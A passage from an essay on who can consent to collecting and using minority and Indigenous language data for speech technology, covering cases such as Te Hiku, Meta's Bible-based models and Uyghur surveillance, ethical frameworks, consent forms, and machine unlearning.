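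Local control can also change which mistakes a developer fixes. In the Far North, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. Leoni and colleagues describe an update that lowered the overall error rate but began to split these words, turning *whakamua* (forward) into the meaningless *haka mua*. Te Hiku's language specialists held the update back until the engineers had fixed the problem, partly by adding about 90 hours of speech from around the country. A company supporting a hundred languages might well have released the update because its overall error rate was lower.

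Speakers from other regions could make a similar complaint about Te Hiku, because Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours the Far North. They also keep the test private to protect the community's control over its data, so outsiders cannot check the scores.

Other local groups besides Te Hiku are making such tools. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that two researchers, Keegan and Eng, made from under eight hours of recordings. The synthetic voice had an error rate of 6.78%. The software can run offline, so people can use it without sending anything to a company.

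### Did Meta have permission to use Bible recordings?

Te Hiku also tests its recogniser against Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech models, which came out in May 2023. Meta trained them largely on readings of the New Testament from two Bible websites and Faith Comes By Hearing, a Christian organisation. It added Bible stories, songs and sermons from the Global Recordings Network. The project produced speech recognition and synthetic voices for 1,107 languages, most of which had neither before.

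Critics have complained that Meta ignored the providers' terms and did not consult speakers. There is little evidence for the first complaint. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, uses Meta's project as one of four case studies of religious texts in NLP and does not accuse Meta of breaking any terms. The Global Recordings Network's website had no clear licence, so Chen and colleagues asked the network for written permission. They also note that Meta never publicly released its own set of these recordings, though it released the models.

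A clearer breach involved JW300, a collection of about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages, which researchers copied from another religious source, the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Masakhane, a grassroots network of African NLP researchers, used it to build translation software until it received legal advice in 2023 that this infringed copyright. Masakhane then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused. An American church was thus able to stop African researchers from using text in African languages, so technology companies are not the only outsiders with this kind of control.

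The second complaint is stronger. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Meta's researchers say they consulted Christian ethicists, who thought most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. This reasonably answers the worry that the project would offend Christians, but it does not show whether speakers of any of the 1,107 languages wanted the software, or whether the people recorded reading the text aloud minded.

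The people who read the scripture aloud have the most personal stake. Most of the recordings have a single speaker, which Meta's researchers considered an advantage for making synthetic voices. In many languages, then, the synthetic voice that anyone can download comes from one person who agreed to read scripture. Hutchinson asks whether such projects followed proper consent practices for voice recordings, and whether someone could identify a speaker and learn their religion, which could be dangerous where people punish converts.

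Many readers might be delighted that their work helped their language, and a church member may trust a missionary organisation more than a tribal council. Other speakers of the same language may see the missionaries as outsiders who came to replace their beliefs, so permission from a religious organisation cannot settle the matter for both groups. Speakers who would have refused can still now benefit from the models, which made less than half as many errors as Whisper in Meta's comparison across 54 languages.

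### Speech recognition and the police in Xinjiang

A state can also be an outside power, and it can use a recogniser in ways that Lionbridge could not. In October 2017, Human Rights Watch reported in *China: Voice Biometric Collection Threatens Privacy* that Chinese police were building a national database of voice samples. People applying for passports in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, had to provide a sample. The police were working with iFlytek, China's leading speech technology company, which said it also had software for Uyghur and Tibetan.

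The police could use both voice identification and speech recognition. Voice identification works out who is speaking and needs samples from that person, but it depends little on the language. Speech recognition needs data in Uyghur, though not from the person under surveillance. A Uyghur who reads sentences for a dictation app could therefore help the police search other people's phone calls, and the reader's individual consent does not protect those people.

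Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In October 2019 the US government restricted exports to iFlytek, citing the company's role in abuses in Xinjiang. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in *The Party's AI* that Chinese institutions were developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly so that the state could monitor what people say in those languages. Neither the restrictions nor the report shows how often the police have used such software on Uyghur calls, and China's secretive government is unlikely to publish that information.

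Some Indigenous assemblies gain privacy by using their own language, and that kind of privacy matters far more in Xinjiang. A good speech recogniser removes it if the police can get a copy, no matter who built the tool. A community that fears its government might therefore reasonably refuse even a tool made by its own members.

### Governments that invited companies in

Almost all Icelanders speak English, and many worry that their language will decline if computers do not support it. Iceland's president at the time, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, initiated a partnership with OpenAI, which the company announced in March 2023. About 40 volunteers, organised with the Icelandic company Miðeind, wrote prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4 model and ranked its answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to improve the model's Icelandic. Icelanders got better Icelandic in a product they were likely to use anyway, while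 OpenAI kept the model and sells access to it. This is close to the arrangement that Jones objected to when Lionbridge proposed it.

Nunavut's government worked with Microsoft to add Inuktitut to the company's translation software in January 2021. Most people in Nunavut are Inuit, and the government has a legal duty to provide services in their language. It supplied translated text and helped check the results. Official documents are much less sensitive than an elder's stories, and the government had already published many of them. As in Iceland, speakers got a free tool that the company owns.

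Two similar cases are closer to Te Hiku. Microsoft's *AI strengthens te reo Māori use at NZ's largest digital news site* describes a project to translate news into te reo with Straker, a translation company. Its Māori co-founder, Grant Straker, grew up when schools discouraged the language, and he calls the project a career highlight. Mahelona says Hawaiians spent a six-figure sum helping the language app Duolingo offer a Hawaiian course. He doesn't want Duolingo to withdraw the course, but he wants the company to give a share of the profits to Hawaiian-language preschools.

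These partnerships show that institutions that care about a language will sometimes accept a foreign company's ownership in return for a useful tool. They do not show that the speakers agreed, because a president, a territorial government and a company founder made the decisions. Similarly, Te Hiku's opposition to Lionbridge does not show that every Māori speaker objected.

The cases also differ in too many ways for control alone to explain the outcomes. Iceland is an independent country where almost every child learns Icelandic, and no American government punished people for speaking it. Māori children were beaten at school for speaking te reo, and Mahelona compares selling the language back to Māori with taking their land and selling it back. Inuit children in Canada went through similar schools, but Nunavut still chose Microsoft, so a history of suppression does not always lead to refusal.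 Nunavut's government could at least decide which texts to hand over, while OpenAI took te reo recordings from the web without asking.

A survey could separate some of these influences. Researchers could describe the same speech recogniser to everyone, but tell some people that their tribe or a local university would own it and others that an American company would. The Indonesian, German and Cherokee surveys did not do this.

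## Who can consent on behalf of a language?

Nobody can consent to every use of a language, and many languages have no council or other body that could claim that authority. A community has a strong claim to be asked about some material, such as ceremonial songs, and about some decisions, such as whether a company should build a translator. Its claim over what one speaker says about her own life is much weaker. People defend community consent by arguing that a language is inherited property, that control over it is part of a people's self-government, or that sharing language data can expose people who never agreed to it. These arguments are easy to confuse, but they support different demands.

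An invented case helps to separate them. Kelmi is a language with 6,000 speakers in a mountain valley and another 3,000 in a city abroad. Mira, who lives in the valley, wants to put her grandmother's stories online, with recordings and translations that anyone may reuse. One story is about a flood, another is about a neighbour's grandfather who gambled away his family's land, and a third contains a funeral song that only certain families may sing. The valley's elected council objects to the whole collection. The emigrants want translation software so that their grandchildren can follow phone calls home, and a company has offered to build it from Mira's stories and whatever else it can find.

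### Is a language collective property?

When Aucán Huilcamán threatened to sue Microsoft over its Mapudungun version of Windows, he called the Mapuche the "natural heirs" of the language, according to Mackinnon (2006), in *Chilean Tribe Sues Microsoft*. The argument behind the phrase goes roughly like this:

1. A people's ancestors made its language, and their descendants have inherited it together.
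2. Heirs may decide how others use what they have inherited.
3. So anyone else who wants to use the language needs the people's permission.

The linguist Geoffrey Pullum rejected the Mapuche claim on the blog Language Log. *Language Ownership and Language Ideologies* (Speas 2013) quotes his view that software in someone's language is "not a threat to, or a theft of, cultural patrimony", and that no people or its leaders should control a language. The obvious reason for this view is that using someone's language, unlike taking their field, doesn't stop them from using it. If programmers in Redmond write menus in Mapudungun, people in Chile can still say everything they could say before.

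Speas points out that a dominant society can nonetheless affect a language from far away, and that a community that has lost its language can't petition to get it back. This is a good reply, but it moves the argument from ownership to harm. If Microsoft's menus were excellent and changed nobody's speech, the property argument would still require permission, but it would need a reason other than harm.

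Mark Liberman, who also wrote for Language Log, worried about the consequences if the law accepted the claim. One was that a company like Disney could end up owning a language, since owners can usually sell what they own. The linguist Jane Simpson answered him in PARADISEC's *Sovereignty over languages and land* (2006). Under a 1976 Australian law, trusts hold land in the Northern Territory for the Aboriginal people traditionally entitled to it, and nobody can buy or sell it. A parliament could create the same kind of title for languages. But Simpson expected the costs to be huge, and thought that politeness, and teaching outsiders what is polite, would usually work better.

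Liberman also asked whether elders who license the use of a language could refuse permission to someone who wants to criticise them. Simpson replied that in the Aboriginal societies she knows, nobody questions people's right to speak their parents' languages. She saw no reason why a community shouldn't refuse outsiders, just as a landowner can stop a critic from putting up a billboard on her land. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the critic can put the billboard across the road, while a journalist who isn't allowed to use Kelmi has no other way to reach people who understand only Kelmi.

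His worst case was a dictator who declares that critics are no longer members of the group and then forbids them its language. PARADISEC's *Power, open access and language rights* answers that most people in a small society are related and depend on one another, which makes it hard to be a dictator. But it concedes that such societies do argue about who someone's real father was, and so about who has a birthright to the language. People who believe they own their language lose something if nobody can own one, but if somebody can, others may lose the right to speak it. The second loss is much worse, though also much less likely. Neither the Mapuche leaders nor the Standing Rock tribe tried to stop their own people from speaking their language.

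Speas reads the Mapuche claim more mildly, taking ownership of a language to be more about responsibility and personal relationships than legal property. In her view, outsiders know the language only partly, so anyone who plans to make a product and call it Mapudungun should consult the people who know it fully. This reading avoids Liberman's worries, but it supports a duty to consult rather than a veto.

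Taken strictly, the property argument covers everything in Mira's collection, including the flood story, because every sentence is in Kelmi. But Mira is an heir too, and so are the emigrants. Co-owners of a house can usually each live in it without asking the others, though none can sell it alone. By the same logic, Mira may tell her stories in Kelmi to anyone she likes. The council has a better case against the company, because the company is not an heir.

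### The claim that endangered languages belong to everyone

Some advocates for endangered languages say that these languages belong to everyone. The linguistic anthropologist Jane Hill called this rhetoric "universal ownership" in her 2002 article *"Expert Rhetorics" in Advocacy for Endangered Languages*, which examined how experts argue for these languages. *Resisting rhetorics of language endangerment* (Davis, 2017) explains that it means telling the public that endangered languages are its own wealth and its own responsibility. Hill had used this rhetoric herself in 1991, when she and Ofelia Zepeda, a Tohono O'odham linguist, called the surviving Native American languages "one of the great treasures of humanity" in *The Condition of Native American Languages in the United States*.

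Hill did not think such phrases were always wrong, but she asked who else was listening and worried that advocates would distress and alienate the communities they meant to help. Davis gives an example from California, where a small Maidu community decided that having outsiders record its language for science did not fit its idea of how a language should exist. A journalist from Wales, who had relatives there, visited for three days and wrote a BBC article titled "The people who want their language to disappear", concluding that valuable knowledge could be "lost forever".

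Pullum's view doesn't lead to this complaint. If nobody owns Kelmi, the company may use whatever Kelmi it comes across, but nobody in the valley owes it a recording. The complaint would follow if everybody owned Kelmi, because a family that kept a song to itself would then be withholding other people's property. A linguist can regret that a song goes unrecorded without believing that everybody owns the language.

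### A people's right to govern its language

Preston Hardison had attended UN talks on traditional knowledge as one of the Indigenous observers, and he found that most Indigenous representatives did not start from property. He described their position in a comment on Kerim's *Languages as Intellectual Property* (2006), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds. They appealed to collective human rights and to their own customary law. Most opposed the existing system of intellectual property, which has let companies patent traditional crops, but they were equally wary of a global commons from which anyone can take. Their argument, applied to language, is:

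1. A people has the right to govern its own affairs through its own institutions.
2. Its language is one of those affairs, because people can only keep a language going together.
3. An outsider who decides how the language is written, taught or automated takes over part of that government.
4. So the outsider should first get the agreement of the people's institutions.

None of this depends on anyone owning the language. Iceland doesn't own Icelandic, but Icelanders would rightly object if a foreign company decided how their language is spelled.

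It does require that a group can hold a right, and philosophers have given different accounts of how. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that a group has a right to something if its members' interests in it justify imposing a duty on others, if they have those interests as members of the group, and if no single member's interest would be enough to justify that duty. One Kelmi speaker's wish to be consulted is hardly a reason to hold up a company's project, but the interest that 9,000 speakers share in how their language develops may well be one.

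Some goods, such as a conversation, exist only because people take part in them together. In *Individuals, Groups, and Rights to Public Goods* (1988), Denise Réaume argued that a right to such a good has to belong to the group, since nobody can enjoy it alone. Her argument applies better to speaking Kelmi than to Kelmi data, because a company can make full use of a file of Mira's stories without anyone else taking part.

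In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka supported "external protections", which shield a minority from the decisions of the larger society, and opposed "internal restrictions", which limit the freedom of the group's own members. The council would be imposing an external protection if it required a foreign company to ask before building a Kelmi translator, and an internal restriction if it forbade Mira to publish a story about a flood.

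Mira's freedom to share her own words is the strongest objection to the council's claim, and international law mostly supports her. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects her freedom to impart information through any medium. Article 27 gives individual members of linguistic minorities, rather than the group, the right to use their language in community with one another. The follow-up post on the PARADISEC blog notes that Article 19 allows limits to protect the rights of others, so a council could argue that publishing in its language violates the council's rights. It would first have to show that it has such a right, which is the point in dispute.

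Kymlicka's distinction is harder to apply to data than to most things. Once Mira puts her stories online for anyone to reuse, the company can use them without asking the council. So the council can protect the valley from the company only by restricting Mira or persuading her to choose narrower terms. When the story is about her own family and a flood, the council should have to persuade her rather than restrict her.

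### Aguilar Gil's case for deciding first

Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk (Mixe) linguist from Oaxaca in southern Mexico, argues that communities should decide together whether they want AI in their languages at all. She doesn't want to keep Indigenous languages out of modern life, and AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) describes her complaint that states encourage storytelling apps in these languages but not systems for healthcare, courts or public offices. In an October 2026 *El País* column, she wrote that if digital technology were a shared good with fair access, nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages in AI, because all languages have an equal right to every use.

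Aguilar Gil objects to doing it under present conditions. AI consumes water, energy and minerals, and she fears that speakers will be adapting their languages to "serve as vehicles for the capitalist system". Marco Martínez, another Ayuujk activist, adds that teaching a language to a machine does not revive it, and he sees no point in doing so if someone else owns the code. People sometimes tell Aguilar Gil that such technology would not exist without capitalism, a reply she calls the "iPhone fallacy", but a community can refuse a translation tool without settling that question.

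Her model comes from the towns of Oaxaca. Two thinkers from the region, Floriberto Díaz and Jaime Martínez Luna, developed the idea of *comunalidad*, a shared life built on land, assemblies, community service, collective labour and festivals. Aguilar Gil coined *tequiología* from *tequio*, the word for this collective labour. An essay published by the AI Now Institute translates her term as technologies made through "collaborative work for mutual support". She points out that the milpa, a traditional farming system, is a technology too, and that nobody pays a licence fee to plant one.

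An assembly that meets before a company, grant or deadline is involved can ask what people need, and may choose a clinic interpreter or a radio station over software. The Kelmi council has missed that chance. The company has already made its offer and the emigrants have already agreed, so the council can only accept, refuse or bargain.

Her argument doesn't resolve Mira's case, because an assembly can outvote one woman, and it is unclear from *comunalidad* itself where the assembly's authority over her stories would end. An assembly also governs only one town, while Ayuujk has more than 100,000 speakers across many towns. Global Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop in Chiapas where fifteen activists who spoke Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol discussed AI and how Indigenous communities could make informed decisions about it. Tsotsil and Tseltal have around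 half a million speakers each. Fifteen people can work out good questions for languages of that size, but they can't answer them on behalf of all the speakers. Aguilar Gil herself acknowledges that it is also difficult to revive a language on anti-capitalist terms without a purism that stops anything from happening.

### May linguists judge what speakers should want?

A people that governs its own language may also decide to give it up. In *Another view of endangered languages*, the phonetician Peter Ladefoged (1992) responded to a group of linguists who had called on the profession to help save endangered languages. He praised their work but thought it would be wrong in some of the African countries where he had worked. Tanzania saw tribalism as a threat to the unity it was trying to build through the spread of Swahili, and he thought it irresponsible to do anything there that might even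 seem to help preserve tribalism. He also described a speaker of Dahalo, a dying language of Kenya, who smiled as he said that his sons spoke only Swahili. The man was proud that they had been to school, and Ladefoged asked who he was to say that the man was wrong.

Nancy Dorian replied in the same journal in 1993. She had studied Gaelic in the fishing villages of East Sutherland in Scotland. Argenter (2026) recounts in *En memòria de Nancy C. Dorian (1936-2024)* that the villagers descended from tenant farmers whom landowners had evicted to make room for sheep, and that their neighbours looked down on them for fishing and for speaking Gaelic. Dorian argued that people give up languages under this kind of contempt, and that their descendants often regret it. In her view, a linguist who stands aside has also taken a political position.

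Davis similarly criticizes journalists who write that communities "simply abandon" their languages without mentioning the boarding schools and other policies that punished children for speaking them. But parents' decision to speak English at home can still be sensible. Speas compares a six-year-old who knows 8,000 words of English and 8,000 of Navajo with a classmate who knows 10,000 words of English and no Navajo. The bilingual child knows more words, but a school that tests only English will treat her as behind. Linguists should not tell her mother what to speak at home, but they have good reason to tell the school to change its test.

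Ladefoged's example also complicates the self-determination argument, because Tanzania governs itself too and had its own views on which languages to promote. If a state may decide for all its citizens, the right meant to protect small languages could be used against them. Letting each language's speakers decide instead requires someone to define the boundaries between groups.

Dorian's point about descendants matters for consent because the grandchildren can't take part in the decision. If Kelmi parents are switching to the national language, it may be impossible to make the recordings later, but publication can wait. So the council has a much weaker case for stopping Mira from recording than for asking her to hold back a particular file. The Maidu community's refusal is different because the people with the knowledge did not want to record it, and a linguist's concern for their grandchildren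 does not entitle the linguist to overrule them.

### Harm to people who never agreed

A speaker can also expose other people, whoever owns or governs the language:

1. Some of what a speaker says is about other people, or is knowledge that others are responsible for.
2. Publishing it can hurt those people.
3. A speaker may accept risks for herself, but not on their behalf.
4. So they have to agree as well.

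This applies to particular material, not to the language as a whole. It gives the neighbour's family a say over the gambling story and the families who sing at funerals a say over the song, but it gives nobody a say over the flood story. Mira would embarrass the neighbours just as much if she told the gambling story in English, so it hardly matters that the story is in Kelmi.

The council may also be the wrong body to ask. If the Kelmi guard the funeral song the way the Pueblos guard some religious knowledge, a councillor may have no more right to hear it than the company does. In that case the council can't check whether the song is safe to publish, and Mira has to ask the families.

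The trouble with this argument is that almost any true story about a village embarrasses somebody. Memoirists often expose their relatives, and few people think the relatives should have a veto. Some secrets also should come out. In the discussion under Kerim's post, John McCreery asked whether protecting knowledge along with its context would include protecting knowledge of how to tie a noose for a lynching. He said he was being deliberately rude, but Hardison later conceded that people had kept slaves and abused women under customary law, and that tradition can't always take precedence.

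So the harm has to be serious, and the secrecy has to protect someone who has a decent claim to it. Breaking the rules about a funeral song probably qualifies, at least for people who believe that singing it in the wrong place is dangerous. Revealing a century-old gambling debt probably doesn't, though Mira would be kind to ask first. If the story were about a councillor's father beating Mira's grandmother, the council's embarrassment would be a poor reason to keep it secret.

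A tool trained on everyday words can expose people even though the words themselves, such as the Kelmi word for bread, expose nobody. Uyghur speech recognition in the hands of the police is one example. No single contributor makes much difference to such a tool, so it is hard to say that any one of them has harmed anybody, and asking each of them separately will not reveal the danger. The harm argument therefore supports a collective decision about ordinary speech, but only where someone dangerous is likely to get hold of the tool. That may not be the case for the emigrants who want to talk to their grandparents.

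### Who speaks for the speakers?

During the Mapuche dispute, the blogger Stentor Danielson wanted to let the Mapuche decide when and how others may use their language, but then asked who speaks for the Mapuche. The PARADISEC post that quotes him adds that most of them may not think of language as property. A Chilean state agency approved the project, while traditional authorities objected to it. *¿Horizontes de neutralidad en el mapuzugun en Chile?* (Alvarado, 2025) examines tensions even among the people reviving the language over whether it can be politically neutral, now that the protests of 2019 and the constitutional drafting of 2022 have moved Mapuche politics to the centre of Chilean life. Someone who wants to learn the language without the politics may not accept a political leader's consent on her behalf.

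When rival bodies claim to represent a language's speakers, a company can approach each one until one agrees. It helps to ask what each was set up to decide. The Kelmi council runs the valley's roads and school, and its voters may never have thought about whether it should make decisions about stories. It can reasonably negotiate with a company about a translator for the school, but it needs a better mandate to consent to the use of every sentence in the language.

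Elders and younger people may want different things. Evangeline Parsons-Yazzie, the main author of a Navajo textbook that Speas helped to write, gave at least the first four weeks of the course to the alphabet and sounds, because elders care so much about correct pronunciation. Some Christian parents worried instead that lessons about culture would teach their children traditional religion. A council of elders could not have spoken for those parents. Argenter explains that the villages Dorian studied also had people who spoke Gaelic poorly and rarely, but whom elders still counted as part of the group. A body of only fluent speakers leaves these people out, though they may most want a dictionary or a parser. Elders have the best claim to decide about the ceremonial knowledge they look after, but that doesn't entitle them to make the final decision about a spellchecker for learners.

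The Kelmi emigrants have as good a claim to the language as anyone in the valley. They could record themselves, and the council would have no more right to stop them than to stop Mira from telling the flood story. But a translator trained on speech from the city will also work on speech in the valley. If people there hold meetings in Kelmi so that officials or a mining company can't follow, the translator would put them at risk for the emigrants' benefit. A vote of all speakers would not settle this fairly, because emigrants can outnumber the people at home, as they do in Te Hiku's five tribes. The valley should have more say over whether the translator is released publicly, and the emigrants should have more say over whether they can have one for their own families.

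National borders also divide speakers of the same language. Kumeyaay people live in both California and the Mexican state of Baja California. An article on Brewminate reports that members of the US communities often regard their dialects as separate languages, and connects this with a wish for local control. On this view, one tribe's agreement covers only that tribe's way of speaking, even if a dataset labels all the dialects "Kumeyaay". In Iraq, a regional government supports Kurdish, but it can't consent for Kurds in Turkey or Iran, who face different risks from software that can process Kurdish.

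Finally, tens of millions of people across many ethnic groups speak Nigerian Pidgin, and no council, assembly or ministry represents them as its speakers. Requiring community consent would bar everyone from collecting data, including speakers who want speech recognition. The self-determination argument cannot be applied here because there is no institution for a developer to ask. Developers have to rely mainly on individual consent, though the harm argument still applies to any data that exposes a particular family or group.

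Requiring approval that nobody is able to give can harm smaller languages too. The PARADISEC post describes signs that archives were starting to refuse Indigenous material because the depositor lacked "community" approval, even when it was unclear who could have given it. The writer feared that much more language material would be lost as a result. An archive that turns away Mira's recordings for this reason is acting without any decision from the community.

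## What should consent to language data collection cover?

Consent should cover what happens to a recording after the session, including who may hear it, whether software may learn from it or copy the speaker's voice, whether anyone may sell the result, and what the collector will do if the speaker wants to withdraw. Recent projects tend to handle the recording session well but later uses badly. A right to withdraw is a poor substitute for asking again before each new use, because nobody can reliably remove a recording's influence from models that other people have downloaded. A small Indigenous nation can insist that developers ask it each time, but a language of forty million people usually has no single body to ask, so its speakers depend more on a good individual consent form and on limits to what developers release.

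### What the existing guidance requires

First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998 because their rights and interests were not being respected, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC, 2022), which looks after the principles. In *Understanding OCAP®*, the centre explains that a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of a project. Access means that First Nations can see data about themselves, whoever holds it, and decide who else can. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes ownership easier to enforce. Distinguishing the principles is useful because a community can be granted one without another. The Standing Rock tribe, for example, was given access to recordings of its elders but not control of them.

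The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are international and more general. They complement FAIR, a set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, because a dataset can be all four and still harm the people it came from. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published CARE in 2019 and calls it a minimum standard in *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025). Institutions should put a community's own rules first where they exist, and should apply CARE to old data as well as new. But CARE doesn't specify whom to ask or what to put on a consent form, so a project can endorse it without changing much.

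Australia's code, from the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS, 2020), is more practical. It requires consent from the group as well as from each participant wherever research involves collective rights, interests or knowledge. It also calls for a written agreement, where practical, covering intellectual property, commercialisation and how to settle disputes. The code extends to companies and to research on old archives, but it is compulsory only for research funded or overseen by AIATSIS, the two main national funders or another institution that has adopted it, so a company spending its own money could ignore it.

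The newest guidance deals directly with AI. In June 2026 the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project, a US nonprofit, published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* with Aidan Pine of the National Research Council of Canada. They call for "free, prior, informed and continued consent", so a company would also need agreement before it releases models, training data or synthetic speech. They suggest ten questions for communities to put to technology companies, which in short are:

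1. What do you intend to build, and how do you get consent before building and publishing it?
2. Where did your training data come from, and how do you treat material in the public domain?
3. What are your policies on finding data and releasing models? (The question cites Meta's Bible-based speech models.)
4. Do your policies follow OCAP, CARE and FAIR?
5. Do you build long-term relationships with communities or consult them only now and then?
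6. Who checks the quality of your models, and how do you know that the speakers you work with have authority to share the information?
7. How do you weigh risks against benefits, and who takes part in that decision?
8. How do you prevent the release of bad models, and what do you do if a community objects?
9. Do you pay communities adequately and share the benefits?
10. What have you done for Indigenous languages so far, and why are you interested in them?

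A company could answer all ten questions politely without changing anything, so a community should also ask to see the consent forms and a list of data sources. The question about authority is the hardest to answer well. A company may hire a fluent speaker to check its translations, but usually nobody has appointed that person to speak for the community.

Pine and the two organisations also want communities to own all the data and models. This goes beyond consent and can conflict with it. Nunavut's government chose to work with Microsoft on a translator that Microsoft owns, and if a people has the right to decide about its language, it should be free to make that choice too.

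### Finding the right people before the money arrives

Together, these documents suggest a procedure. Suppose a university wants to record 50 speakers of Kelmi, the invented language from the mountain valley, and train a speech recogniser.

The university first has to work out who has authority, preferably before it applies for funding, because a funded project already has a deadline and deliverables. Researchers can easily go wrong by starting with someone they already know, such as a helpful teacher, and seeking a council's signature later. AIATSIS tells researchers to work with representative organisations or with people who hold cultural authority, such as elders. For Kelmi, that means working with the council on the recogniser and with particular families on any funeral songs. It would be much simpler for everyone if the university did not record songs.

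### Explaining the internet to people who have never used it

The university then has to explain its plans. Robinson (2009), in *Informed consent among analog people in a digital world*, describes how hard this was during a year with the Dupaningan Agta, hunter-gatherers in the northern Philippines whose language has about 1,400 speakers. Most could not read, and they had no experience of the internet. Robinson told them she was writing a dictionary and recording them, and asked whether she could "share the recording with my companions". They always said yes and took little interest in the question.

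She never explained archives or the internet, and later wished she had asked who would be allowed to see the material: nobody, part of the community, the whole community, or everyone.

Another linguist, Claire Bowern, had argued that people who have never used the internet cannot meaningfully agree to put material online. Robinson replies that keeping the material offline also decides for the speakers, and is just as paternalistic. The Agta enjoyed the recordings, never told her to keep anything secret and were pleased that others would learn about their language. She adds that nobody expects speakers to understand relative clauses before they consent to a grammar, so they need not understand the internet either. In her view, researchers should explain as well as they can, keep asking as the work develops, and respect the speakers' answers even if they are not fully informed.

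She is right that withholding material is also a choice, but the comparison with relative clauses is weak. Speakers lose nothing by misunderstanding relative clauses, but if they misunderstand the internet, a joke they recorded about a neighbour may reach that neighbour unexpectedly. "Everyone" may also mean only the people a speaker can imagine, which might not include a company on another continent. Robinson's question covers who may see or hear a recording, but not what they may do with it. Software can now copy a voice from a sample, so a collector should also ask whether a machine may speak in the person's voice, ideally after playing an example.

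Demonstrations probably work better than longer forms. Robinson avoided reading out her university's form because she thought it would make people understand less, and she recommends showing them a mock-up of the web page on a laptop. It also helps if someone participants know does the explaining. *Recognizing Every Voice* (2025) describes a project on the speech of rural women in India who speak Bhojpuri, a language with around 50 million speakers. Local health workers helped explain the research, the pay and how the team would store the recordings. The women trusted these workers, though it may be awkward for them to refuse a health worker whose help they might need later.

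### One signature for everything

Community consent should come before individual consent. Otherwise the university will go to the council with 50 forms already signed and argue that it is too late to object. But people may find it hard to say no once their council has said yes. AIATSIS requires researchers to respect individual consent even when they have collective consent. The university should therefore ask each person privately and not tell the council who declined.

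The form should also let people agree to some uses of their data and refuse others. *RedVox* (2026), a collection of speech in five European languages for testing the safety of speech models, asked separately for consent to release recordings, so people could take part without having theirs published. Its participants were researchers, who understand data release better than most people do, so Kelmi speakers would need the choice even more. Their form could have separate boxes for archiving, speech recognition, synthetic voices, commercial use and public release, although each box adds something to explain.

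### Payment and access

The agreement should also settle what speakers will get. Robinson promised her main consultant that his family would not go hungry while she was there and that she would buy a water buffalo when she left. She kept both promises. This was generous, but someone who depends on a researcher for food can't easily refuse the next request, which is one reason AIATSIS wants ethics panels to consider payments to participants. Payment also shouldn't give the collector the right to every future use, as it did in the Lakota consortium's release forms.

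Access can also fail for practical reasons, such as when speakers are given a hard drive of unlabelled files that nobody in the valley can open. AIATSIS asks for results "in a form that is useful and accessible". For Kelmi speakers, that might mean recordings they can play on a phone, sorted by speaker and story.

### Asking again before each new use

Two years later, a company offers to build a telephone banking service from the Kelmi recordings. The speakers agreed to research, and it is easy to treat that as consent to commercial use. *WolBanking77* (2025) is a dataset for teaching software to recognise what a Wolof-speaking bank customer wants. Its consent form lets the linguist share recordings with researchers and speakers of the language for cultural and scientific purposes. The form does not mention a bank using the recordings in a product.

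The *Access Conditions* of PARADISEC, an archive in Australia, rule out commercial products. Companies with access may use the recordings to develop algorithms, such as speech recognition, but may not include the data in models. This distinction is hard to apply because developing a speech recogniser normally means training a model, and people could disagree about whether a model "includes" the recordings it was trained on.

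It is simpler to go back and ask the speakers, but the university has to be able to find them. Many projects replace names with numbers to protect privacy. If a project destroys the list that links names to numbers, it can't ask anyone again or delete one person's recordings on request. Projects should keep the list, encrypted and separate from the recordings.

Some projects release data under terms that let people reuse it without asking for consent again. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes a project that worked with a local community group in Peru and released its recordings for anyone to use for any purpose. Speakers who understand these terms can reasonably agree to them, but they are consenting once to uses that nobody has thought of yet.

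The speakers recorded in old archives may be dead. Where asking individuals is impossible or impractical, AIATSIS requires a waiver from an ethics committee with experience in Indigenous research, together with some other Indigenous oversight, such as collective consent. AILLA, the Latin American archive that holds some of the Mixtec recordings, lets depositors restrict a file because the speaker's family or community wants this, or because nobody could obtain informed consent.

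But families can disagree, and a grandson who wants to hear his grandmother may be horrified by a machine that talks like her. Members of the Mohawk community objected to any use of the voices of the dead. New consent forms could prevent some of these problems by asking speakers how their voices may be used after their death and who should decide.

### Withdrawal after training

Withdrawal is simple until someone trains a model or shares the files, because the university can delete the recording. Archives can also remove material. The Endangered Languages Archive's *How to use the archive* invites people to write in if they think something should be taken down, but a speaker first has to know the recording is there.

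Deleting a recording does not change a model that has already learned from it. A speech recogniser learns by adjusting millions of internal numbers to improve its transcripts. Each speaker's recordings change many of the same numbers, so there is no separate part to delete for one speaker. The sure way to remove a speaker's influence is to train the model again without their recordings. Retraining may take little computing for a small Kelmi recogniser, but a large company is unlikely to do it for one person in a model of a thousand languages.

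Researchers are looking for ways to remove the influence of a speaker's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, which they call machine unlearning. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Ok, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an English recogniser on 100 speakers and then tried to remove the influence of five. To test the result, they trained a second program to predict from the recogniser's internal activity whether a speaker had been in the training data. On the five speakers, this program scored 60.1% before unlearning and 52.6% afterwards, almost the same as the 52.7% for a recogniser trained without them. The recogniser still transcribed the five well, getting about 10% of their words wrong. After unlearning with two older methods, it got over 99% of their words wrong, which would make it useless to speakers who had withdrawn consent.

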